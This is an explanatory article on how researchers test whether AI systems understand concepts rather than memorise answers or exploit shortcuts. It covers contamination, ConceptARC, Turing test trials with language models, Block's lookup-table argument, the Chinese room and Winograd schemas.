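# Testing whether artificial agents understand the concepts they use

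## What a test of understanding has to show

A test of understanding is meant to show whether an artificial agent grasps a concept or only reproduces answers that someone else worked out. An artificial agent is a computer system that takes in requests or observations and answers or acts. The most familiar kind is the language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Proposals for tests of understanding date back to Alan Turing's in 1950. They range from holding a free conversation with a machine to teaching it an invented language and judging how it argues. As in a classroom, a correct answer in any of these tests may be memorized rather than understood.

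Suppose two pupils have had a lesson on prime numbers. The first can recite that a prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. When asked whether 91 is prime, she guesses yes because it looks like one. The second pupil tries the small primes in turn. 2 fails because 91 is odd; 3 fails because it goes into 90; 5 fails because 91 doesn't end in 0 or 5; but 7 works, since 7 times 13 is 91, so 91 is not prime. He can add that if 7 had failed too, he could have stopped there, because the next prime is 11 and 11 times 11 is more than 91. When a classmate claims that all odd numbers are prime, he can give 9 as a counterexample.

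The second pupil understands the concept in a workable sense because he can apply it to new cases, draw its consequences, and notice and correct misuse. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from a similar idea in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things connect, which lets an agent cope with new circumstances. They also note that on many accounts a concept has to allow for a difference between correct and incorrect use.

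However, a third pupil could have memorized the factors of 91, which appear in many textbooks and web pages because teachers like to use a number that looks prime. A teacher can rule this out with a child by asking about 119 (7 times 17) or 8,633 (89 times 97). Ruling out memorization is most of the work when testing a system trained on much of the public web.

### Definitions that ask for more

Not everyone accepts that skilled use is enough for understanding. Philosophers have no single account of understanding, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021) calls a "protean concept". *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that it is a mistake to expect one. Producing coherent language, connecting words with things and working out what a speaker wants are different kinds of understanding, and a system could have the first without the others.

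The most common extra requirement is contact with the things that words refer to. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a machine could have a meaning of their own, rather than one supplied by the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more characters. (John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about fluent answers produced by rule-following alone, is an older, related argument.) *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) sets out a similar worry about language models, using apples as its example. A model that has only processed text has never touched or tasted an apple and could not sort apples from oranges, so it is unclear how its word "apple" could be about apples. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, argues that ChatGPT does not understand because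 it has no direct link, through senses and movement, to what its words refer to.

The replies mostly deny that each speaker needs that link personally. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having been near it because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit reference in the same way, a reply that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) take from Mandelkern and Linzen in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo, 2023) argues that some models already have the right historical and causal relation to the world, particularly those that developers have adjusted using people's judgements of their answers, and that bodies and senses are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) disagrees,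 arguing that models get around the grounding problem without solving it because the text already carries meaning that people put there. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

How much this matters depends on the concept. Piantadosi and Hill point out that even for people, "justice", "quark" and "prime number" do not rest directly on perception, and that much of their meaning lies in their relations to other concepts, which text can supply. But some philosophers hold that nobody fully grasps "red" or "pain" without having seen red or felt pain. Text can still teach a system something about colour. Abdou and colleagues found that text-only models arrange colour words internally in a way that resembles the arrangement of colours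 in human perception. Someone who thinks experience is necessary can reply that knowing how colours are related is different from seeing one, and no test question would change their mind.

In their section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues usefully separate the question of what understanding is from the question of how anyone could reliably tell that a system has it. A question-and-answer test can check how a system uses a concept. Whether understanding is anything more than use is still open to argument, and passing a test based on the working definition does not settle it.

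### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, that developers train to predict what comes next in a text. They feed in a passage, compare the network's prediction with the word or word fragment that actually follows, and adjust the numbers to reduce the error. They repeat this over an enormous amount of writing. After "The best pet is a", for instance, the trained network should rate "dog" and "cat" as likely. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions.

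Training can produce any internal arrangement that lowers the error, including simple ones that don't require understanding. The simplest is a memorised answer, which the model reproduces from stored question-and-answer material without working it out. Memorisation becomes a serious problem for testing when the training data contains the test questions or their answers, which is known as contamination. This happens easily because test makers publish their questions online and developers gather training text from the web. The journalist Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included portions of two well-known test sets. For many other models, nobody outside the company can check whether the training data includes test material.

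A shortcut is a surface pattern that yields right answers on a test without the concept the test is meant to measure. Ananya gives an example from a test of common sense in which the machine has to say what a pronoun stands for. A tree crashes through a roof, the speaker says "now I have to get it repaired", and the machine must decide whether "it" is the tree or the roof. A person pictures the scene, but a model can answer correctly just because "roof" and "repaired" appear together in print far more often than "tree" and "repaired". Yanai Elazar and colleagues checked for this in 2021 by giving RoBERTa, a language model of the time, nonsensical versions of such sentences, which people would not be expected to answer correctly. Guessing should have scored 50% at most, but the model scored at least 60%. Shortcuts are harder to catch than memorised answers, because a memorised answer doesn't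 help with a new question, while a shortcut still works if the new question contains the same pattern.

A correct answer to a problem with several steps can mislead, because the steps may be wrong. Nouha Dziri and her colleagues examined the intermediate steps in GPT-3's multiplications and sometimes found a correct product after incorrect steps. GPT-3 is an old model, and its arithmetic is weak evidence about current models, but their intermediate steps can be checked in the same way.

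Training can also move a network from memorisation towards a general rule. Beckmann and Queloz describe an effect called "grokking", in which a network first memorises its examples, seems not to change for a long time, and then abruptly starts getting unseen cases right. Its internal complexity usually falls as this happens, which suggests that a compact rule has replaced a long list. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that one model can contain both sorts of mechanism, a rule for one task and a stored list for another. If they are right, a tester has to ask whether a model understands a particular concept within a particular scope, meaning the set of questions that the claim is supposed to cover, rather than whether the model as a whole understands.

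### Why an exam for people may not work on a machine

Teachers rarely worry about this, with good reason. They can infer a pupil's understanding from the pupil's answers because everyone knows how people go wrong. No ordinary pupil can memorise ten thousand factorisations, so twenty right answers about unfamiliar numbers are strong evidence that the pupil has a method. Pupils who have misunderstood primes also tend to make the same mistakes, such as calling 1 or 91 prime or leaving out 2 because it is even, so a good exam tests those cases.

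A test that shows understanding in a pupil may not show it in a language model, which can store far more and makes mistakes where no teacher would look. In work described by van Duijn and colleagues, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-4 decode messages in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding task was the same. Newer models that write out their reasoning do much better on such tasks, but the likelihood of the answer still affects their accuracy. Other models could name a celebrity's parent but then fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk on the subject, says that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system.

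Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving human tests to AI to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but nobody would conclude from a zero that the robot had died. Exams and psychological tests are likewise made for people. Their makers calibrate them on a defined group, and psychometrics has formal conditions for using a test on a new group. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and build new ones. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, agree that the assumptions behind human tests may not hold for AI, but they would keep the comparison with people as a starting point, as long as nobody treats the human way of doing a task as the only real one. Their advice seems more usable for concepts such as "prime", which people invented and for which people's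 standards decide what counts as correct. On either view, an exam score alone, whether low or high, is weak evidence about whether an AI understands a concept.

### Passing the wrong system and failing the right one

A system can pass a test without having the concept, or fail the test despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate these errors with one student who cheats and does well and another who knows the material but fails because of nerves. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance (what a subject does on a given occasion) from competence (the underlying ability).

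The extreme case of the cheating student is a lookup table, which pairs every possible input with a ready-made output. A giant table of memorised sums would do well in an addition exam, but Millière and Rathkopf deny that it would be competent at addition, since it could not handle a sum outside the table. They would accept a method of adding that no human uses, as long as it is general.

Like an anxious student, a language model can do badly on a test for reasons other than a lack of understanding. Hu and Frank tested whether models distinguish the grammatical "every child has studied" from the ungrammatical "every child have studied". Asking a model which sentence was better often gave worse results than checking which one it treated as more probable. The question added a second task, judging sentences, to the one under study. Other researchers had reported that people beat language models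 on deeply nested sentences, but Lampinen noticed that only the people had received instructions and practice. When a few examples were added to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for both errors from a single experiment. The experiment used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule in words, then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that were wrong.

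When the grids were given as tables of numbers, with a digit for each colour, OpenAI's model o3 solved about 76% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people who worked from pictures. That score alone does not show that o3 has the concepts, because about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. One puzzle called for the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed taking the values that occur least often, sorting them by size and returning the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the rule depended on the digits assigned to the colours, not their positions, so renumbering the colours could break it.

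When the models were given pictures instead of numbers, the error was in the opposite direction. o3 produced a correct grid in only 29% of cases but stated the intended rule in 40%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a correct grid in 6% and stated the intended rule in 24%. A tester who looked only at the grids would have concluded that the model lacked the concept in many cases where it had described the concept correctly but failed to apply it.

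| ConceptARC, with Python tools for the models | Correct grids | Intended rule stated | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, grids as numbers | 76% | – | about 27% of correct grids |
| o3, grids as pictures | 29% | 40% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, grids as pictures | 6% | 24% | – |
| People, grids as pictures | 73% | – | about 7% of correct grids |

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because nobody tested people on the number version, where they might also have found shortcuts, and about a fifth of the rules that people gave for correct answers were too unclear to classify. Solvers may also not have used the rules they stated, although Beger and colleagues found that grid and rule agreed in over 90% of the cases they examined. The three models have newer successors, but *Beyond Prediction* (2026) suggests that the gap remains. In that study,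 models often predicted new cases accurately but failed to recover the whole concept that had generated the examples.

Guarding against one error can make the other more likely. An agent is less likely to have a stored answer to an unusual question, but the question is also more likely to require a skill unrelated to the concept.

### Understanding and consciousness

Under the working definition, understanding a concept depends on what an agent can do with it. Consciousness, in its most disputed sense, means there is something it is like to be the agent, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. Sentience is narrower and means experience that feels good or bad. Van Duijn and colleagues stress that both can occur without mental skills, and vice versa. A machine could in principle have the skills and feel nothing, while most animals are plausibly sentient even though they would do badly on tests of self-monitoring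 or of reasoning about other minds.

The word "consciousness" also names a concept, which an agent may or may not understand. A neurologist who has never had a migraine can recognise one, predict its course and correct a patient who uses the word for every headache. Similarly, an agent might use the concept of consciousness well without being conscious. Presumably a mouse can also be conscious without having the concept.

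Understanding and sentience both come up in debates on moral status, the question of whether a being's interests count for its own sake. Sentience bears on it directly, because a being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering. Van Duijn and colleagues list emotional dependence, misplaced trust and manipulation among the risks of seeing a mind where there is none, and large-scale moral error among the risks of denying one that exists. Understanding matters mainly because it affects whether an agent's reports count as evidence. When a person reports being in pain, listeners believe her partly because they assume she knows what "pain" means. Language models learn from human writing that is full of such reports, so a model can produce the sentence whether or not it understands or feels anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this difficulty the gaming problem. A report from an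 agent that is only repeating the sentence is worthless as evidence, but an agent that understands the word is making a claim that can be examined, even if it turns out to be false.

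## The Turing test and the machine that stores every answer

The oldest proposal for testing whether an agent understands its words or only repeats them is to hold a conversation with it. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought it absurd to answer "Can machines think?" by surveying how people use the words, so he replaced the question with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who has to work out which is the woman while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

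In most later versions, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the pass mark people sometimes cite, fooling 30% of interrogators for five minutes, comes from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

Turing compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a poet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line of the poet's sonnet. The poet says that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the poet replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Someone who had only memorised the sonnet could recite the line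 but couldn't answer the first question. The test therefore guards against memorised answers by letting the interrogator raise any subject and follow up any reply.

Turing proposed passing the game as a sufficient but not necessary condition for thinking. He accepted that a machine might think differently from a person and so fail, just as a man pretending to be a machine would fail because he is slow at arithmetic. Failing is therefore weak evidence that a machine cannot think, and most of the debate has been about what passing would show.

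### Language models take the test

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a first trial in which each interrogator talked for five minutes to either a person or a machine. Interrogators judged the language model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. The machine's task was easier because interrogators had no second conversation for comparison.

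The same researchers then ran a version closer to Turing's (*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, 2025). They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Each interrogator saw two conversations side by side, one with another participant and one with a machine, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

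The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The researchers gave some models a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, and background information such as recent news. They told others to also play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. They had chosen this character, and the two models that played it, after trying five sets of instructions and seven models.

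| How often interrogators chose the machine as the human | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, playing the character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, short instruction | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short instruction | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short instruction | 17% | 25% | 21% |

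An interrogator who guessed would pick the machine as the human half the time, so Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its score was not significantly below 50%. Both models passed when they played the character, and interrogators judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human in nearly three games out of four. ELIZA's low score shows that the interrogators were not just guessing. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) also reports a pass in a smaller Finnish-language trial from May 2026, which only 36 people completed.

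These results are weaker evidence of understanding than the word "pass" suggests, because few interrogators examined the machine as Turing imagined. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of games and questions about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators most often explained their choices by pointing to style, such as a typing mistake. One of the more reliable signs of a person was not knowing something that any AI should know, so a model that explained prime numbers faultlessly might well have lost the game as a result.

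Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems. They also argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the result, since the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game. This is a fair defence of the result as a finding about imitation. But a model can seem human in a five-minute chat about video games without applying any difficult concept, so the trial gives little evidence about whether it could apply one.

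### A stored reply to everything

A better interrogator with more time could set a proper oral examination, but an older objection would still apply. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy wrote in 1956 that it is possible in principle to design a machine with a complete set of ready-made responses to all possible inputs. Such a machine, they wrote, would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but would not fit the usual idea of it. Shieber (2007) quotes the passage in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*.

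The philosopher Ned Block developed the objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was willing to ignore the problem of gullible interrogators and to suppose that everyone could agree on which replies are sensible. His target was the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone might say. The argument against it has five premises:

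1. People can type only so much in an hour, and there are finitely many ways of filling that hour with typed sentences. The number of possible one-hour conversations is therefore enormous but finite.
2. A very large team with enough time and money could in principle list all the conversations in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what one particular person would say, such as Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha.
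3. A simple machine could use this list to converse. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. After the interrogator's second sentence it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it carries on like this for the hour.
4. The machine therefore has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything that anyone could type in that time.
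5. The machine is not intelligent. It only matches sentences, and the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

Replying sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, and how a system produces its replies matters too. The same argument applies to understanding. If an interrogator asked the machine whether 119 is prime and then claimed that all odd numbers are prime, the machine could answer the question and correct the claim well, because somebody wrote both replies down in advance.

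The argument depends most on the fifth premise. Block supports it with a story about a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Spectators think his games are brilliant until they learn what he is doing, and then they stop crediting him with the skill, although the moves are the same. Block denies that this reasoning would credit every machine's intelligence to its programmers. If programmers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, what it did with those methods would be its own achievement, whereas a programmer has already thought of any good pun the stored-reply machine makes.

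McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes the fifth premise. He supposes that cognitive science might one day produce a working computer model of a human mind. An automatic procedure could then convert the model into a table with the same replies, without any programmers thinking them up. He argues that anyone who credits the model with mental states should also credit the table with them. This weakens the idea that the thinking must have happened in the programmers' heads. It is less convincing about the table, since copying out all of a pupil's answers does not obviously produce a second pupil who can work things out. *Behaviorism and psychologism* offers a different reply, that the machine's linguistic behaviour is enough to show its lack of intelligence, without appeal to its inner workings.

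The machine runs out of replies after an hour. Block argues that this limit isn't a cheat, because the programmers could prepare for a test of any length fixed in advance. He adds that people have limits too, since few could keep up a conversation for ninety years.

### How big the table would be

A more damaging reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose an interrogator may type a single message of 1,000 characters, each chosen from a set of 100 letters, digits and other signs. The machine would have to store an answer to each of 100^1000, or 10^2000, possible messages (a 1 followed by 2,000 zeros), but the observable universe contains only roughly 10^80 atoms.

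Most of those messages are gibberish, but excluding them does not help much. Block considers a rough estimate of 10^1500 meaningful conversations of 100 sentences. McDermott limits the interrogator to short messages composed mainly of the 10,000 most common words and still gets more than 10^367 possible messages at each turn. A table covering fifty turns would have more than 10^17,000 entries.

Shieber estimated that a physically possible table could cover less than a minute of conversation. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, the amount in the answer to one yes-or-no question. At 200 words a minute and five letters a word, that is about 17 bits a second, and each bit doubles the number of possible conversations. By this rough calculation, there are more than 10^185 possible conversations after 37 seconds, which is about the number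 of cubic Planck lengths, a unit far smaller than any atom, in the observable universe.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque gives a more manageable example in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). A person who cannot add sits in a room with a book. People outside hand in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to hand back each total. The book has ten billion chapters, each chapter has ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to find the chapter and the second to find the section, and continues this way until the twentieth number leads to an entry containing the total. Anyone using this book would give correct sums without adding, which is the situation Block describes.

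But the book would need 10^200 entries, one for each possible list. With 10^80 atoms in the universe, each atom would have to store 10^120 entries. (Levesque allows for 10^100 atoms, which makes no practical difference.) A partial book would not work either. A book with 10^20 entries, about the most anyone could build when Levesque wrote, would have a 1 in 10^180 chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

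Levesque describes a pamphlet that could replace the giant book. It contains a ten-by-ten table of single-digit sums and instructions for using it. The person adds up the rightmost column, writes down the last digit of the result, carries the rest to the next column and repeats. Children learn this method at school, and Levesque argues that a person who memorised the pamphlet would really be adding. The pamphlet also needs hardly any change to handle longer lists or longer numbers, whereas the giant book is useless for any list it doesn't contain.

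His argument is also limited when the table is small enough to build. A table for adding two ten-digit numbers needs 10^20 entries, which is physically possible, so correct answers to those sums would not rule out a table. A short, narrow test may fail to rule out memorised answers that a broader test would exclude.

### Can a conversation rule out the table?

An interrogator sees only a few of an agent's possible replies. To infer a general capacity from these, Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. In such a proof, one party puts random challenges to another, and each correct response makes it less likely that the second party is bluffing.

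Suppose an agent counts as having a general capacity if it can answer at least half of the questions in some large set. A tester draws questions from the set at random, and the agent gets more than three-quarters of them right. An agent without the capacity could do this only if the draw favoured the questions it could answer. For k questions, the probability of that is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

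No agent could have a general capacity for conversation by storing a reply for every case, because the table of replies would not fit in the universe. An agent that passes a long enough test must therefore produce its replies in some more compact way. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson also stresses that a complete table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, since each extra character multiplies its size. The methods that computer scientists regard as efficient need resources that grow much more slowly.

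Block anticipated this kind of answer. His argument concerns what intelligence is, so it needs only a machine that is logically possible, even if the laws of physics forbid it. He also says that anyone who adds "without an enormous table" to the definition of intelligence has already accepted that a system's inner workings matter. Shieber concedes that such a machine is conceivable and that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that this makes no practical difference, because the test can reveal the relevant fact about the inner workings from the outside.

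Shieber's position is more useful to someone who has a real machine to test. The size argument applies to the 2025 trial. Llama 3.1 405B has about 405 billion adjustable numbers, so it cannot contain anything close to a full table of five-minute conversations and must have produced at least some of its replies by a more general method.

### Compact programs with shortcuts

However, a program that uses a more general method than a complete table does not necessarily understand the concepts. It may rely on shortcuts, as ELIZA did. Block describes how ELIZA looked for key words and ranked them, so that "My father is afraid of everybody" triggered a stock reply about fathers. When it found no key word, it could return to an earlier remark, such as one about a boyfriend, and ask whether that was related. Block suggested that a machine with a fairly small table and some such tricks might do as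 well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and wander off the subject.

McDermott thought this far too optimistic. He considers an interrogator who says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine for the name. A full table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program can store the name once and look it up later. But tricks like this barely reduce a number as large as 10^17,000. Reducing the table to a practical size would mean dealing with grammar, meaning and the way conversations move between topics, which is serious research rather than a bag of tricks. In 2013 McDermott was sure that no chatbot of the kind then available could pass the Turing test. Language models have since passed a five-minute version. Any shortcuts they use came from training and may be ones that no programmer would think of.

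Levesque argues that if a system can't use a table of stored answers, the only way to get the sums right is to add. This is persuasive if the system gets every list right, but much less so if it gets right the lists that testers happen to check. Someone could work out the last digit properly, estimate the rest, and satisfy a marker who looked only at the last digit and the rough size of the total. Some language models have added certain longer numbers more accurately than shorter ones, which would be strange if they were carrying digits from column to column.

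Shieber's calculation has a similar gap when it is applied to actual conversations. His probabilities assume that the tester draws questions at random from the whole set. Interrogators ask what people usually ask, and a system trained on human writing has had the most practice with those questions. A thousand correct answers about weekends and favourite films would not show how the system handles an unusual question about prime numbers. To catch shortcuts, a tester has to inspect the model's internal computation or choose questions on which the shortcuts fail. Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which a small change alters what a pronoun refers to, were meant to be such questions.

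### The Chinese room

John Searle's objection to the Turing test is broader than Block's, because it applies even to a compact program without any shortcuts. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a large book of instructions. People outside pass him messages in Chinese. He follows the instructions, which refer only to the shapes of the characters, and passes out replies that a native speaker could have written. The book is a program, and Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs one. Since he still doesn't understand Chinese, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the program is. Block objects only to a machine whose processing is extremely simple, and he believes that some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent.

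The best-known answer, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that includes the book, and the whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not, just as a person can understand English although no single brain cell does. Searle responds by imagining that he memorises the book and throws it away. He would then be the whole system, and he says that he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

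Levesque replies that this depends on what is in the book. Someone who memorised a good enough Chinese–English manual would have learnt Chinese. A book that produced perfect conversation without teaching the language would have to resemble the impossible book of sums. This is an argument by analogy because, as Levesque acknowledges, nobody knows what an adequate book for Chinese would contain. His comparison explains why Searle's story seems so convincing. Readers tend to picture a man looking up replies, but no book of replies could be large enough.

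The adding room also shows that someone could have a skill without fully understanding the concept behind it. Levesque accepts that a person who memorised the pamphlet might never have heard of addition and might not realise that the symbols were numbers. This person could handle new lists, but the pamphlet would not help him say whether the order of the numbers matters, or explain what is wrong with a restaurant bill whose total is less than one of its items. He would have only part of the concept under the working definition. A conversation can include questions like these, so a book that could deal with any conversation would have to cover the consequences and misuses of addition as well as the procedure.

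Proponents of the robot reply accept that a program shut in a room might not understand, and propose putting it in a robot with cameras and limbs. The robot could then connect the Chinese word for "apple" with apples by seeing them and picking them up. Harnad similarly argues that words need a link to things through the senses and movement, so he has proposed a Total Turing Test. As McDermott describes it, this test requires a robot to do everything that people can do in the world of objects and other people.

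Searle answers that the man in the room could do the robot's processing too. The signals from the camera would reach him as more symbols, and his replies would move the robot's arms, but he would have no idea that any of it concerned apples. Supporters of the robot reply can respond, as with the systems reply, that the understanding belongs to the whole robot and not to the man. Searle denies that any performance, in conversation or in the world, is enough to show understanding, so he would reject the Total Turing Test as he rejects the original. Under the working definition, which judges understanding by use alone, performance can be enough.

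## Questions built or altered so that a remembered answer fails

A tester can prepare questions on which memorised answers and shortcuts give the wrong result, whereas the Turing test leaves the questions to an interrogator. One way is to write pairs of questions that look almost the same but have different answers.

### Winograd schemas

Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis contains the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Most readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators. Levesque, who devised the adding room, proposed in 2011 to test programs with pairs like this, which he called Winograd schemas. He developed the idea with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in a 2012 paper. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues,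 2022) sets out the rules for a good schema and explains how programs passed the test.

The best-known schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The reader is asked what is too large, and the answer is the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", the answer changes to the suitcase. To get both right, a reader seems to need to know that a thing won't fit into a container if the thing is too big or the container is too small.

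The tester uses only one sentence of each pair, chosen at random. Any clue that both sentences share, such as which noun is nearer to the pronoun, points to the same answer in both, so a program that relies on it will be right half the time, no better than guessing. People score about 95%.

The changed word could still reveal the answer, and two of the rules address this. The first excludes pairs like "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" (or "carcinogenic"), since pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. The second excludes sentences like one in which a race car passes a school bus "because it was going so fast", since "race car" and "fast" often appear together in print and a program could find the answer by counting how often they do. Writers don't usually call trophies large or suitcases small, so a text search was not supposed to help with Levesque's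 schema.

In a 2014 lecture, Levesque asked whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Hardly anyone had written about crocodiles in steeplechases, so a program could not look up the answer, but a person can work it out from the length of a crocodile's legs and the height of the hedges. A program that said no whenever it found no record of such a thing would also be right about the crocodile. It would be wrong about a gazelle, so the question works better when paired with the same question about a gazelle. It also works better unpublished. People have been repeating the crocodile question since 2014, so a program may now remember the answer.

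### How the challenge fell

The only Winograd contest took place in 2016. Six programs attempted 60 pronoun questions, and the best scored 58%. Researchers then tried language models trained on large amounts of text, and often trained them further on similar sentences. On a standard set of 273 Winograd sentences, one of these models reached 72.5% in May 2019 and another 90.1% that November.

Some researchers had expected this. Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow kind of question without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student could probably crack the test. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, built the first system to do much better than chance. He, Davis, Morgenstern and their co-authors now accept that the sceptics were right and that solving Winograd schemas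 does not show common sense.

Part of the problem was that word associations are enough to find the answer in 37 of the 273 sentences (13.6%), which the rules forbid. One of these is the sentence about the tree that crashes through a roof. In another, Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and "he will be moving out of it on Thursday". A Google search in 2021 reported 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and 2 for "moving out of his new house".

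These sentences cannot explain the whole rise, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would score about 57%. Elazar and colleagues offered three further explanations: lenient scoring, subtler patterns that remained in the sentences, and knowledge that leaked in from the training text. Scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these. The third is not obviously a fault, since a model that had learnt from its training text that large things don't fit into small containers would have learnt what the test was meant to measure. It would be a fault if the training text included the trophy sentence along with its answer, which is quite possible because Davis had put the collection on the web.

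Kocijan and colleagues also report that models that chose the right noun often could not give the right explanation, or even pick it from a list. They made their wider complaint about AI's lack of common sense in 2022, when systems were much weaker than today's. Their point about the test still holds, because a program trained on one kind of pronoun question may have learnt to answer only that kind.

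### Filtering out the easy questions

Good schemas are hard to write. Davis wrote most of the collection himself, at about three an hour, and had to abandon many promising sentences. In one, "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish", replacing "foolish" with "worthless" was meant to change what "them" refers to from the mistakes to the books. But people talk about foolish mistakes far more than foolish books, so a program could answer the "foolish" version from word associations alone.

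*WinoGrande* (2019) tried to solve the shortage of test sentences by paying people online to write roughly 44,000 of them, each with a blank in place of a pronoun. According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), each writer got a random topic to discourage repetition, and other workers checked that the sentences were clear to people.

The researchers suspected that the collection still contained patterns that nobody could see in a single sentence. If writers tended to mention the more successful of two people first, for example, each sentence would look fine, but a program that had seen thousands of them could use the habit to guess answers. To find such patterns, the researchers used the language model RoBERTa to turn every sentence into a list of numbers. They then trained many very simple programs, each on a random part of the collection, to predict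 the answers from these numbers. They removed sentences that more than 75% of the programs got right, and repeated the process on the rest.

Only 12,282 sentences survived the filter, a little over a quarter of the original set. The simple programs probably weren't reasoning about fit or fear, so their success suggests that shortcuts were common even in sentences that people had carefully written and checked. The filter may have discarded some good sentences too, because RoBERTa's numbers could already reflect some knowledge of what the sentences meant.

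The best model at the time scored 79.1% on the filtered set and over 90% on Levesque's original challenge. People scored 94% on the filtered set, and GPT-4 later reached 87.5%. *WinoWhat* (2025), which gives these figures, rewords the WinoGrande sentences while keeping their meaning, and the models it tested did worse on the new wording. A filter can remove only the shortcuts that the filtering programs find, and a stronger model may find others. WinoGrande lacks some of the protection in Levesque's design, because many of its sentences have no twin. Kocijan and colleagues also consider many of its sentences flawed.

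### Changing the rules of a familiar task

A tester can also change one rule of a task that a model does well. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) did this with eleven tasks, including addition, chess and drawing. The method of solving each task stayed the same, but the usual answers became wrong.

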